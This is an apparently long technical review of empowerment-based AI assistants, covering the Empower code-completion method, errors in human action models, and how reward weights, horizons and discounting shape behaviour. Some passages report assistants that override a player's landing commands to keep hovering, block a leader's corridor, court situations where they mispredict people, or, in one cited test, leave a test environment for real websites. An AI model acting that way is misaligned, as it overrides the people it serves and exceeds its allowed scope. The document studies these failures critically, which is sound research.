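Empower is based on the idea that predictable text gives the person little influence, so they lose little if the assistant writes it. They then spend their effort where several continuations are plausible. The paper's summary for general readers describes this as completing the "easy tasks" and leaving the person the interesting work.

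In the loop example, suppose each token has one alternative. The programmer's next token has an entropy of 0.08 bits if they write everything themselves and 0.97 bits if they accept the suggestion. Accepting it gives them no new options, but they reach the important choice sooner. They also keep the smaller choices as long as they read the suggestion, because they can reject it in the 8% of cases where they wanted to write something else.

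Empower also avoids a problem with using entropy as a reward. An assistant rewarded for a person's uncertainty can increase its reward by making them undecided, as the ruined path at the fork showed. Empower calculates its estimate on finished programs before training begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. Every example the assistant imitates is text that the original writer chose, followed by a stop.

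However, a suggestion can also stop where the programmer has no real decision to make. After 22 tokens with a probability of 99% each, the next token takes the total over the threshold even if it is just as predictable. The programmer then has to type something trivial or wait for another suggestion.

The derivation also doesn't determine what the threshold should be. The simulated experiments used 0.32 bits, but the study with real programmers used 4 bits, because people in a pilot tended to prefer that version. A threshold of 4 bits allows any suggestion to which the model assigns a probability above 6.25%. Three consecutive choices between two equally likely options add up to only 3 bits, so this assistant could learn to make all three for the programmer. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that people want an assistant to stop at every decision.

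Such an assistant might be useful simply because it saves people time, since a threshold on probability selects suggestions that are likely to be right. That reason would justify the same rule even without the idea of empowerment. Good results would support the rule, but they wouldn't show that it helped by increasing the writer's influence.

### An exact measure of the wrong thing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents entropy as an upper bound on influence, but the two are equal when the state is the text. The resulting text shows which token the person wrote, so the term subtracted from the entropy, the uncertainty about the token given the text, is zero. Empower therefore estimates immediate choice, the entropy of the person's next action.

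Looking further ahead wouldn't change this. Unless someone deletes the token, it is still in the text a thousand tokens later, so the text still reveals it completely. The difficulty is that the text records every choice equally well, whether or not the choice affects anything else.

Suppose a programmer is equally likely to name a variable `total` or `result`. That choice has an entropy of 1 bit, although the program does the same thing either way. A few lines later, they write `<` 95% of the time and `<=` 5% of the time. This choice determines whether the program works, but its entropy is only 0.29 bits. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant would learn to stop before the variable name. In the 95% of cases where the programmer writes `<`, which has a surprisal of 0.07 bits, the training example would have the assistant write it, if the rest of the suggestion left room under the threshold.

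If the state recorded what the program does instead of its text, the name would give the programmer 0 bits of influence and the comparison would still give 0.29, so the comparison would correctly rank above the name.

### How often unpredictable tokens matter

Research on code completion suggests this is a practical problem. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code from Codex, an early code-writing model. In one condition, the editor highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%. In another, it highlighted tokens that most members of an earlier group had edited when correcting the same code.

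Programmers left 73.9% of the improbable tokens unchanged, compared with 80.9% of the other tokens in that condition. They left only 35.3% of the tokens chosen on the basis of earlier edits unchanged, compared with 87.1% of the others. Low probability was therefore a poor guide to where people needed to make edits. Codex often assigned low probabilities to the start of a loop or the name of a new variable, where many answers would have been fine. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, it added an unwanted zero to every answer, and highlighting improbable tokens did not mark the error.

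The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the second method used earlier corrections that people had made to the same three programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues were also looking for mistakes, and a programmer can make an important decision without correcting anything. But an assistant that writes the predictable text will also write predictable mistakes, which the programmer then has to notice.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls high-entropy positions in a language model's reasoning "decision points" and cites evidence that they steer the model towards different lines of reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens involved in planning have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning, and many of the rest only vary the wording. If the same were true of people writing code,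 an assistant that stopped at every surprising token would leave the programmer most of the important choices, along with many more unimportant ones.

Important tokens can also be hard to recognise by eye. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found single tokens, some of them spaces, that greatly changed the text that followed.

### Measuring the consequences

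A more direct test is to replace a token and check whether the outcome changes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) does this by having a language model continue the text several times after each substitution. Its example is "company" and "company's", which can look like a fork in an entropy test because the model gives both a substantial probability. Continuing the text shows that the choice makes little difference.

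An assistant could do the same with code by finishing the program several times with each candidate token and running the results. The variable name would then score close to zero. But this would again require the extra computation of rollouts. With five candidates and ten continuations each, the assistant would have to generate 50 programs to score one token, while Empower can score every token in a program in a single pass of the language model.

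EELMA, the contrastive estimator of Song and colleagues, also measures consequences, but for language model agents rather than the people who use them. It can distinguish between actions that are equally hard to predict. For example, a correct password and a mistyped one may look equally random, but only the correct one opens the administrator's pages. When GPT-4o operated a shopping website, EELMA's estimate averaged 0.27 bits for entering valid login details, far more than for entering invalid ones.

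The same study compared this estimate with simpler measures of variety, including the entropy of an agent's actions. Across agents operating several websites, EELMA's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with how well they did, while the correlations for the simpler measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. In a customer service test, more capable models made fewer distinct requests, so one measure of variety ranked the models in almost the reverse order of capability. These results are evidence against using the entropy of actions to compare agents, but they don't directly test Empower, which compares places within a text.

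An estimate can also measure consequences that don't matter. One model that Song and colleagues tested had a high empowerment estimate on a copy of Reddit, even though it failed most of its tasks there. In 40% of its runs, it went to real websites outside the test, and the variety of pages it saw there raised the estimate.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can be arbitrarily large for capacity. In their example, a robot can either let a person operate a board of seven switches or let them reach any of four goals. Over three steps, a person who flips one switch or none at each step can produce 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The goals allow only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity would choose the switches, even though the person then can't reach any goal.

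Effective empowerment would avoid that mistake if the person pursued their goal single-mindedly. They would never touch the switches, so their measured influence would be 0 bits with the board and 2 bits with the four goals, if each goal were equally likely. But some arbitrary choices in writing are unavoidable. A programmer has to name each new variable, for example, so such choices appear in almost every program and raise the estimate.

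### Assistants that act for longer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* says the idea should extend beyond suggestions to agents that automatically take actions the person would predictably have taken. The paper leaves even general programming to future work, and no direct follow-up seems to have tested the method on agents that work through long tasks.

The threshold rule would need changes first. An agent can edit a file in many ways that the person would find equally acceptable. If a comment has ten equally likely wordings, choosing one takes 3.32 bits of information, ten times the smaller threshold, so the agent would stop to ask about the wording. Raising the threshold would avoid the interruption but would also let the agent make real decisions without asking.

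Errors are also more serious when an agent acts automatically. If the model assigns a 99% probability to the person deleting a folder, the deletion carries 0.01 bits of information, the same as an equally predictable bracket. A programmer can reject the bracket before it enters the code, but the agent may delete the folder before anyone objects.

*Hedwig* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, with a coding agent that uses its past interactions with a developer to judge when to involve them and when to carry on. Its survey found that developers want different levels of control in different situations, and their preferences may change as they come to trust the agent or as the stakes rise. Such an agent could learn that a developer always wants to approve deletions, however predictable they are. But it has to learn this from the developer's responses, whereas Empower was designed to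 work without them.

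## What a wrong model of the person's actions does to the estimate

None of the estimators described so far has to guess what the person wants, but each assumes something about what the person does. The assumption takes a different form in each:

| Estimator | Human action model |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | The person can take any listed action at any time and picks among them at random |
| Transition matrix | The person will keep moving as they did in the records |
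| Immediate choice, in the larger games | The helped agent's own policy |
| Contrastive encoders (ESR) | The actions in the replay buffer |
| Surprisal of text (Empower) | A language model's predictions |

ESR learns a model of the person's habits from the actions in the buffer. The encoder φ′ predicts the future without taking the person's action as input, so it has to average over those actions, and that average is the model. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes ESR as needing no human model, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to write one down.

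Even a policy taken directly from the helped agent can involve an assumption. In the foraging game, the simulated leader had learned a value for each action rather than a probability. Franzmeyer and colleagues converted the values into probabilities with the noisily rational formula, in effect with β = 1. Two actions worth 1 and 0.9 then have probabilities of 52% and 48%, so the estimated immediate choice is almost 1 bit. An agent that always takes the better action would have an immediate choice of zero. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change which action is better, but it would lower the estimate to 0.84 bits.

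### Real actions and a wrong prediction

In the ratio behind effective empowerment, the top (the probability of an outcome once the action is known) depends on how the world works, while the bottom (its probability beforehand) also depends on the person's habits. Suppose an assistant watches real actions and knows their effects, but gets the bottom of the ratio from a wrong human action model. Let *p* be the true distribution of outcomes and *q* the one that the model predicts. Multiplying and dividing by *p* inside the logarithm splits the estimate into two parts:

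$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(S^+\mid s,A^H)}{q(S^+\mid s)}\right] = I(A^H;S^+\mid s) + D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The estimate equals the true influence plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true outcomes and the predicted ones. This divergence is never negative, so the estimate is never too low.

For example, a person at a fork goes left or right equally often and always reaches the room they chose, so their influence is 1 bit. If the model assigns a 90% probability to going left, each left turn scores log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and each right turn scores log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The average is 1.74 bits. With a probability of 99.9%, the average would be 4.98 bits. A choice between two actions can't carry more than 1 bit, so in this case the designer could tell that the estimate was too high.

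The error can't exceed the divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the modelled ones, and it shrinks when actions affect the outcome less. If the wind determines which room the person reaches, the model predicts the outcomes correctly however wrong it is about the person's actions, and the error is zero.

An assistant that maximises this estimate has a reason to seek situations where it predicts the person badly. Suppose the person always goes left at a second fork, but the model gives this a probability of only 1/4. Every left turn scores 2 bits, although the person's true influence there is zero. The assistant would lead the person to this fork and away from one where they use both exits. If the assistant keeps learning, further observation should correct the model and remove the false bonus.

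This kind of error can arise in ESR just after a person changes their habits. The encoder that takes the person's action as input may still predict that action's effects well, while φ′ still reflects the old mixture of actions.

### When the actions also come from the model

An assistant that uses a simulated stand-in for the person takes both the actions and the predictions from the same model, so its estimate is correct for the stand-in but can be too low or too high for the person. If the person goes left at the first fork half the time and the stand-in goes left 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.47 bits instead of 1. If those rates are swapped, the estimate is 1 bit instead of 0.47.

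The table compares the two methods in bits, assuming that each turn leads to a different room with certainty:

| Person goes left | Model expects left | True influence | Real actions, modelled prediction | Both from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |

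In the fourth row, the model reverses the direction of the person's preference, but the estimate in the last column is still exactly correct because equally strong preferences for left and right carry the same amount of information. A designer who checked only the estimates would miss the mistake, but comparing predicted actions with real ones would reveal it.

The same error in the probabilities also affects the estimate more for some people than for others. If the person goes left half the time and the model predicts 60%, both methods are off by only 0.03 bits, in opposite directions. If the person always goes left and the model predicts 90%, the estimate is 0.15 bits too high with real actions and 0.47 bits too high with modelled ones. Models of people with strong habits therefore need to be more accurate. The decisive person's influence scores zero even under a perfect model, but that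 is a separate problem, because the estimate is correct and the measure is flawed.

### When a language model stands in for a writer

Empower scores real text against a language model's predictions, so it makes the first kind of error. Averaged over the tokens the person might write, the surprisal is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2\hat\pi(A^H\mid s)\right] = H(A^H\mid s) + D_{KL}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

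where π_H gives the person's own probabilities and π̂ the language model's. The average overstates the entropy of the person's writing by the divergence between the person and the model. It doesn't matter whether the model is too confident or too unsure. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A model that gives the common token 99% produces an average surprisal of 0.68 bits, and one that gives it 50% produces 1 bit.

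An overconfident language model can lead the assistant to make a real decision for the programmer, even when the model overstates the programmer's influence on average. Higher surprisal does mean shorter suggestions, but Empower applies its threshold to the tokens in each text, not to the average across texts. Suppose a programmer writes `<` 60% of the time and `<=` 40% of the time, while the model gives `<` a probability of 99%. The average surprisal is 2.67 bits, compared with a true entropy of 0.97 bits. But in the 60% of programs that contain `<`, its surprisal is only 0.01 bits, which is below the threshold of 0.32, so the assistant learns to write it. With the correct probability, the surprisal would be 0.74 bits and the assistant would stop.

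The risk depends on how closely the writer, the scoring model and the eventual user resemble one another. In the simulated tests in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the language model that played the programmer, Gemma, had also written the training programs. When the experimenters gave that role to a Llama model, they used Llama to generate new training programs. The tests therefore show that the method works with two different writers when the assistant is trained on text from the writer it helps, but they don't cover an assistant trained on one writer's text and helping another.

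### Mislabelled actions

Suppose an assistant that works from video mislabels one turn in ten at the fork, at random. In its data, a turn labelled left then leads to the left room only 90% of the time, so the label leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The assistant therefore estimates the person's influence at 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, when the true influence is 1 bit.

If the mislabelling depends only on the action, it can lower the measured influence but never raise it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that a noisy copy of an action can't carry more information about the outcome than the action itself.

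The error can change how places rank if the assistant sees the person's actions more clearly in some places than in others. If the person has 1 bit of influence in both the hallway and the living room, but the assistant mislabels 10% of their actions in the dim hallway and none in the living room, it would estimate 0.53 bits for the hallway and 1 bit for the living room. The assistant would then have a mistaken reason to keep the person in the living room.

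Labels can also inflate the estimate if the assistant infers the action from its result. On a slippery floor, where the person reaches the room they chose 80% of the time, their influence is 0.28 bits. If the assistant labels the action "left" whenever they arrive in the left room, the label always matches the outcome, and the estimate rises to 1 bit. The estimate would still be 1 bit if the wind determined the room and the person had no influence. A labelling system therefore has to use only what is visible before the outcome, such as the direction in which the person starts to walk. This is difficult because the easiest way to recognise an action is often to see its result.

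### Actions the person cannot perform

Rollout estimators make no assumptions about a person's habits, but their assumptions about the person's abilities can still be wrong. The grid assistant of Du and colleagues assumed the person could move to any free neighbouring cell, which was true of the simulated person but may not be true of someone with a motor impairment.

A wheelchair user is at a junction where boxes block all four exits. Two exits are level and two have steps, and the assistant has time to clear only two. If it assumes that the person can use any exit, it estimates 1.58 bits for every pair, because clearing any two gives three outcomes, including staying put. It therefore has no reason to prefer one pair to another. The person's true capacity is 1.58 bits if both cleared exits are level (one of the six possible pairs), 1 bit if only one is level (four pairs), and zero if both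 have steps (one pair), which leaves the person stuck.

An estimator based on observed movement would avoid this mistake if its data showed the person using the level exits and never the steps. But it would also leave out any level exit the person could use but hasn't tried.

Some impairments make actions unreliable without making them impossible. Suppose a person with a tremor presses the wrong one of two buttons 30% of the time. The button pressed determines the outcome, so an estimate based on button presses is 1 bit, while one based on the person's intentions is only 0.12 bits. Steadying the person's hand would raise the intention-based estimate to 1 bit but leave the button-based estimate unchanged, so an assistant that maximised the button-based estimate would have no reason to steady it. Du and colleagues gave some of their simulated pilots faults of this kind, but their variance estimate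 did not account for them because its rollouts apply random commands directly to the lander.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the same mistake in goal inference. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. An assistant that measures capacity would instead credit the shopper with two options when they had noticed only one.

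Adding an impossible action to the list can only raise the capacity estimate or leave it unchanged, and omitting a real action can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect on goal inference is less regular. In simulated grids, Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong list of options often did not change what the robot did. In the worst cases, the robot concluded that the person had made the worst possible choice for their true goal, and so inferred nearly the opposite of what they wanted.

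Freedman and colleagues also point out that a robot can easily detect that its list of the person's possible actions is incomplete when the person does something that isn't on it. The robot can then fall back on some safe behaviour, and an assistant that estimates influence could do the same. The opposite mistake, listing an action the person cannot take, is harder to detect, because someone who never uses the steps may be unable to climb them or may have no reason to.

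### Errors about later actions

The effect of an action also depends on what the person does next. Suppose they choose one of two rooms at random, then switch rooms with a probability of 5% at each later step. The assistant believes that they switch 10% of the time. The influence of the first choice on where they are later is:

| Later steps | True influence | Estimate | Estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
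| 1 | 0.71 bits | 0.53 bits | 26% |
| 3 | 0.43 bits | 0.20 bits | 54% |
| 10 | 0.09 bits | 0.008 bits | 91% |

The error in bits grows for the first few steps and then shrinks because the true influence is disappearing, but the error as a share of the true influence keeps growing. The estimate therefore undervalues an action whose effects last far more than one with an immediate effect, which matters when the assistant compares the two.

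In the extreme case, an estimator tries each first action and then moves the simulated person at random, as Yang and colleagues' algorithm does. If that person is as likely to switch between two rooms as to stay, their first choice has no influence on where they are after one more step. A real person who picks a room and stays there has 1 bit of influence for as long as they stay. Random later actions are therefore a poor model of people who carry out plans.

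ESR learns from complete runs, so it doesn't have to predict each later step and combine the predictions. Its errors about later actions come from the data. If the person in the buffer wandered more than the current person does, ESR will underestimate how long the effects of every action last.

### When the person adapts

A human action model that was once correct can become wrong because the assistant is useful. Suppose a person has two exits, one with a jammed door, and has used the other exit on all 400 recorded visits. The assistant repairs the door, and the person starts to use each exit half the time. If the assistant doesn't distinguish visits before the repair from visits after it, the new behaviour shows up slowly:

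| New visits | Share through the repaired door, in all records | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 400 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 1,600 | 40% | 0.97 bits |

The true value has been 1 bit since the person changed their habits. An assistant that spends several hundred visits looking for the benefit of a repair may conclude in the meantime that repairs are hardly worth making.

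If the assistant recorded whether the door worked, it would separate visits before the repair from visits after it, but it would have to learn from scratch what the person does when the door works. If the person didn't notice the repair for a week, the new records would correctly show no change in their effective empowerment, and the assistant would have no reason to keep the door working. A simulator's estimate of the person's capacity would rise as soon as the door worked.

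An estimate can also be too high because the person has adapted to the assistant. Someone who learns that the assistant usually opens the door may wait instead of trying the handle. Old records still show them using the handle, so the assistant credits them with influence they no longer exercise.

The simplest remedy is to give old records less weight or discard them, since they describe the person as they used to be. But an estimate from fewer observations is less accurate, and discarding too many records leaves too little data to describe the person well.

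Evidence from small grids is somewhat reassuring. In their main experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the simulated leader first, then froze it while the assistant trained. When they repeated the grid experiments with both agents learning from scratch at the same time, every test had the same outcome. The assistant updated its transition matrix frequently during training. But the researchers recorded only whether the assistant ended up opening a door or keeping out of a corridor, so its estimates could have been quite inaccurate without changing the result. The leader also had a single fixed target, which left it little room to develop new habits.

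Du and colleagues dealt with differences between people in another way, by pretraining the lander assistant with a simulated pilot and then continuing to train it while each participant played. This let the assistant's policy adapt to the participant, but the empowerment estimate didn't adapt because its rollouts always used random actions.

### Which errors change what the assistant does

An assistant compares situations, so an error in its model matters only if it changes which situation scores higher. Suppose the person goes left half the time at every fork, but the model puts the probability of going left at 90%. An open fork then scores 1.74 bits instead of 1, while a fork with only one open exit still correctly scores zero, so the assistant still prefers the open fork. In the earlier example, the assistant chose the wrong fork because the model was right about one fork and wrong about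 the other.

A theorem in the literature on goal inference describes the harmless errors exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use it to decide when an inferred reward is as good as the true one. An estimate of influence serves as the assistant's reward, so the theorem applies to it too, as long as the estimate stays fixed. Two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

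- **Scaling.** The error multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution.** The error varies with the next state but averages to zero for each state and action.
- **Potential shaping.** The error adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) when the state changes from *s* to *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state.

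Adding the same amount to every reward is potential shaping with a constant Φ. The theorem assumes that runs never end. If the assistant can affect when a run ends, a constant error can change its behaviour, as with the leftover terms in ESR.

Any error outside the three harmless patterns changes the order of at least some policies, though not necessarily which policy is best. Errors in a human action model will seldom fit those patterns, because people are more predictable in some places than in others. For example, poor lighting, an unfamiliar kitchen or a newly repaired door affects the estimate in particular states.

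If every estimate is within 0.1 bits of the truth, the assistant still correctly ranks any two situations whose true empowerment differs by more than 0.2 bits. But errors can add up over a run. With γ = 0.9, an error of up to 0.1 bits at each step can change the discounted total by up to 1 bit, so the policy that looks best may be as much as 2 bits worse than the best one.

### Comparison with reward inference

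Researchers have studied the effect of a wrong human action model much more closely for reward inference than for empowerment estimation. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, at least when actions are continuous.

Their example uses a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter, θ, is near 0 if they prefer low numbers and near 1 if they prefer high ones. If they pick 0.9, then under a noisily rational model this is evidence that θ is high. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are about a billion times as likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9 as the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, people hardly ever pick a number in it, so the model describes almost all their behaviour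 correctly. Yet the assistant's one observation is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the person would have to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that the assistant happened to see. They also prove that the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the divergence between the person and the model. This bound requires, roughly, that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again.

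Estimates of influence don't have the first problem. When the assistant scores real actions against a modelled prediction, and knows the effects of each action, the error is at most the divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. This is true however the person's behaviour depends on their reward. A rare oddity such as the attraction to 0.9 hardly affects the estimate, because the estimate is an average in which the oddity has almost no weight. When the actions also come from the model, the error can be several times the divergence, but with a finite list of actions it still approaches zero as the model improves.

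This advantage applies only to errors in the probabilities of the current action, not to errors about what the person can do or what effects actions have. An accurate estimate of influence also gives the assistant less information than an accurate reward, because it doesn't include which options the person wants.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is for reward inference. Hong and colleagues found that in simulated grids and a lander game, errors in the inferred reward grew less than proportionately as the model of the person got worse. They also had ten people play the lander game, and the players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

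Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild mistakes in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between rewards, which can be large for two rewards that put all policies in the same order and small for two that put them in opposite orders. Their own measure is based on the ordering of policies. The objection also applies to errors in an influence estimate measured in bits, so a small average error doesn't guarantee good assistance.

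Inferring reward also requires explaining the person's behaviour, while estimating effective empowerment only requires predicting it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward instead of a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one. Across several kinds of irrationality, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. An assistant that records how often the person takes each route doesn't need to know why, and it can check its predictions against what the person does next. It can't check a list of abilities this way, so estimates of capacity lose part of this advantage.

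### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the human action model and measured the resulting error in an empowerment estimate. The closest work is *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants for a building task by solving assistance games. It trained assistants with each of eight human models, then paired them with all eight and measured how much of the structure each pair completed. The best assistants were trained with piKL models, which combine imitation of people with planning, and the worst with models that treat people as rational or noisily rational. The choice of human model can therefore greatly affect how well an assistant helps, but these assistants reason about the person's goal, so the study doesn't measure the effect on an empowerment estimate.

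The missing experiment would be fairly simple. In a small grid with a simulated person whose policy is known, researchers can calculate effective empowerment exactly. They could then gradually replace the true policy with a wrong one, as Hong and colleagues did for reward inference, and record the error in bits and the point at which the assistant's choices change.

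## Turning the estimate into the assistant's reward

An assistant can hold a person back even when its estimate of their empowerment is accurate, if the designer sets up the reward poorly. The designer has to decide how much the estimate counts relative to other rewards, how far into the future it extends, and how much later estimates count compared with the current one.

### How much the estimate counts

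Du and colleagues add the estimate to an ordinary reward:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

The original reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The weight, *c*_emp, is zero or more. It matters only if there is an original reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

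In the lander game, the original reward is for landing at the right site, so the assistant is already trained for the kind of task the player has. The empowerment estimate is added to this reward as a bonus. The assistant's input includes the player's last 20 commands but not the site. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues pointed out that the assistant could try to infer the site from these commands, which would make the method a mixture of goal inference and empowerment.

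Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the assistant hovered and could prevent landing.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, running out of time costs 100, and the variance averages 25 at every step in the air. The player could land after 300 steps, or the assistant could hover until the time limit of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the totals are:

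| Weight | Land after 300 steps | Hover until time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100.1 | −99.8 |
| 0.001 | 107.5 | −75 |
| 0.1 | 850 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 75,100 | 249,900 |

The landing reward arrives once, while the bonus arrives at every step, so hovering earns more total reward than landing once the bonus's weight exceeds about 0.011. At the smallest weight, the bonus adds at most a quarter of a point over the whole flight and has almost no effect. The assistant includes the bonus in the values it compares before overriding a command, so once the bonus dominates, a command to descend looks like a mistake.

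Because variance depends on units, a weight that works in one program may fail in another. If positions were measured in units one tenth the size, hovering would bring the assistant more reward at any weight above about 0.0001, so a weight of 0.001 would be too high.

Finding a good weight also takes some knowledge of what the person wants. Du and colleagues could count successful landings, but the designer of a household robot that doesn't know its owner's goals has no such score and would have to rely on something else, such as complaints or how often the owner resists the robot's help. A high weight may also change the behaviour the designer observes. One reviewer warned that an overly aggressive assistant could alter how people act, and a player who has lost control of the lander may stop steering.

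Another option is to reward changes in the estimate instead of its level:

$$R(s, s') = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c_{\text{emp}}\left[\gamma\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s') - \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)\right]$$

Rewarding the change in the estimate is potential shaping, so the assistant gains nothing by staying where the estimate is high, provided that the estimate counts as zero once a run ends. The drawback is that a fully trained assistant should then behave as if there were no bonus, so the bonus can help only by speeding up learning. Du and colleagues hoped for faster learning, among other things, but they rewarded the level of the estimate.

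### The horizon inside the estimate and the discount outside it

An assistant looks ahead in two ways. The horizon determines which of the person's future states count towards the estimate at one moment. The discount factor determines how much the assistant cares about the estimates it will get at later moments. Yang and colleagues keep the two apart. Their estimate looks *H* steps ahead, and the assistant's objective adds up these estimates over a run of *T* steps:

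$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_H(s_t)$$

Suppose a crate limits a person to 2 bits of influence. The assistant needs three steps to move it. The person has 1 bit during those steps, because the assistant is in the way, and 3 bits afterward. If the discount factor is 0, the assistant compares 1 bit now with 2 bits now and leaves the crate alone. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the run is very long, leaving the crate gives a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits, while moving it gives 24.6. In a run that long, the assistant moves the crate whenever the discount factor is above about 0.79.

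If the horizon is too short to include the space behind the crate, the estimate returns to 2 bits after the move instead of rising to 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving the crate is then worth 17.3 bits, less than the 20 for leaving it. No discount factor can reverse this while the person stays where they are, because the estimate includes the drop during the move but not the gain from the new space. If the person later walks up to where the crate stood, the estimate does include that space, even with the short horizon. A high discount factor can therefore make up for a short horizon, but only if the person goes close enough to the new space for the estimate to include it.

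*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses γ for both settings, which makes them easy to confuse. In the paper's test that changed only the discounting, a greedy assistant, which takes the most empowering action at each step, did far worse than the standard version with a discount factor of 0.9.

The greedy assistant's reward included states many steps ahead, but those states came from runs with the assistant's current policy. If freeing a trapped person takes two pushes on a block, and the assistant seldom follows the first push with the second, the first push rarely leads to a future in which the person is free, so its estimated benefit is small. With a discount factor above zero, the value of the first push also includes the higher estimates that become available once the block is halfway out, so the assistant can learn to free the person.

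The right weight also depends on the discount factor. One bit of empowerment per step adds up to 10 bits at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 bits at 0.99, while a one-time reward for finishing the task doesn't grow like this. A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 may need to make the weight on empowerment about ten times smaller to keep the same balance between the two.

### The door and the dead end

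Franzmeyer and colleagues varied the horizon and the discount factor in two small grids, where the assistant was rewarded only for how much choice the simulated leader had. In one grid, a door that the assistant can open separates the leader from its goal. With short horizons, the assistant left the door shut. In the other grid, the goal is in a dead end, down a narrow corridor that the assistant can block. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant blocked the leader's way to the goal.

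A simplified version of the dead end shows how this happens. A corridor of four cells leads off the middle of one side of a room that measures three cells by three. The leader's goal is the last corridor cell. It usually heads straight there, but it occasionally takes every other available step, including standing still, so discrete choice counts every cell within reach. If the assistant stands in the first corridor cell, the leader waits at the entrance. The number of cells within reach is:

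| Leader's position | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance, corridor open | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| First corridor cell | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Second corridor cell | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Third corridor cell | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Goal, at the end of the corridor | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Entrance, corridor blocked | 4 | 9 | 9 |

With a horizon of 1, stepping aside raises the leader's score from 4 to 5 at the entrance. The leader then walks past three cells that score 3 and stays at a goal that scores 2. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.1 gives most weight to the first step, so it values the open corridor at 5.3 and the blocked one at 4.4, and it steps aside. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the open corridor at 25.4 and the blocked one at 40, so it blocks the corridor. The assistant in effect keeps the leader away from a place with few options, and its reward doesn't account for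 the leader wanting to be there.

The switch happens at a discount factor of about 0.47 with a horizon of 1, and about 0.66 with a horizon of 3. With a horizon of 6 or more, the assistant keeps out of the way at any discount factor, because even from the far end the leader can walk back and reach more cells than someone shut in the room could.

At the longest horizon in the table, every position with the corridor open scores 13, so the assistant cannot use the estimate to choose among them. The hundred-step horizon in the maze has the same drawback.

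Opening a door also increases the number of cells the leader can reach only if the horizon is long enough. In this example, a door replaces the corridor. It opens onto a one-cell doorway and a second room of the same size, and the leader starts in a corner farthest from the door. With horizons of 1, 2 and 3, the leader can reach 3, 6 and 8 cells, whether the door is open or shut. At a horizon of 4, the leader can reach 10 cells with the door open and 9 with it shut. At a horizon of 8, the counts are 19 and 9.

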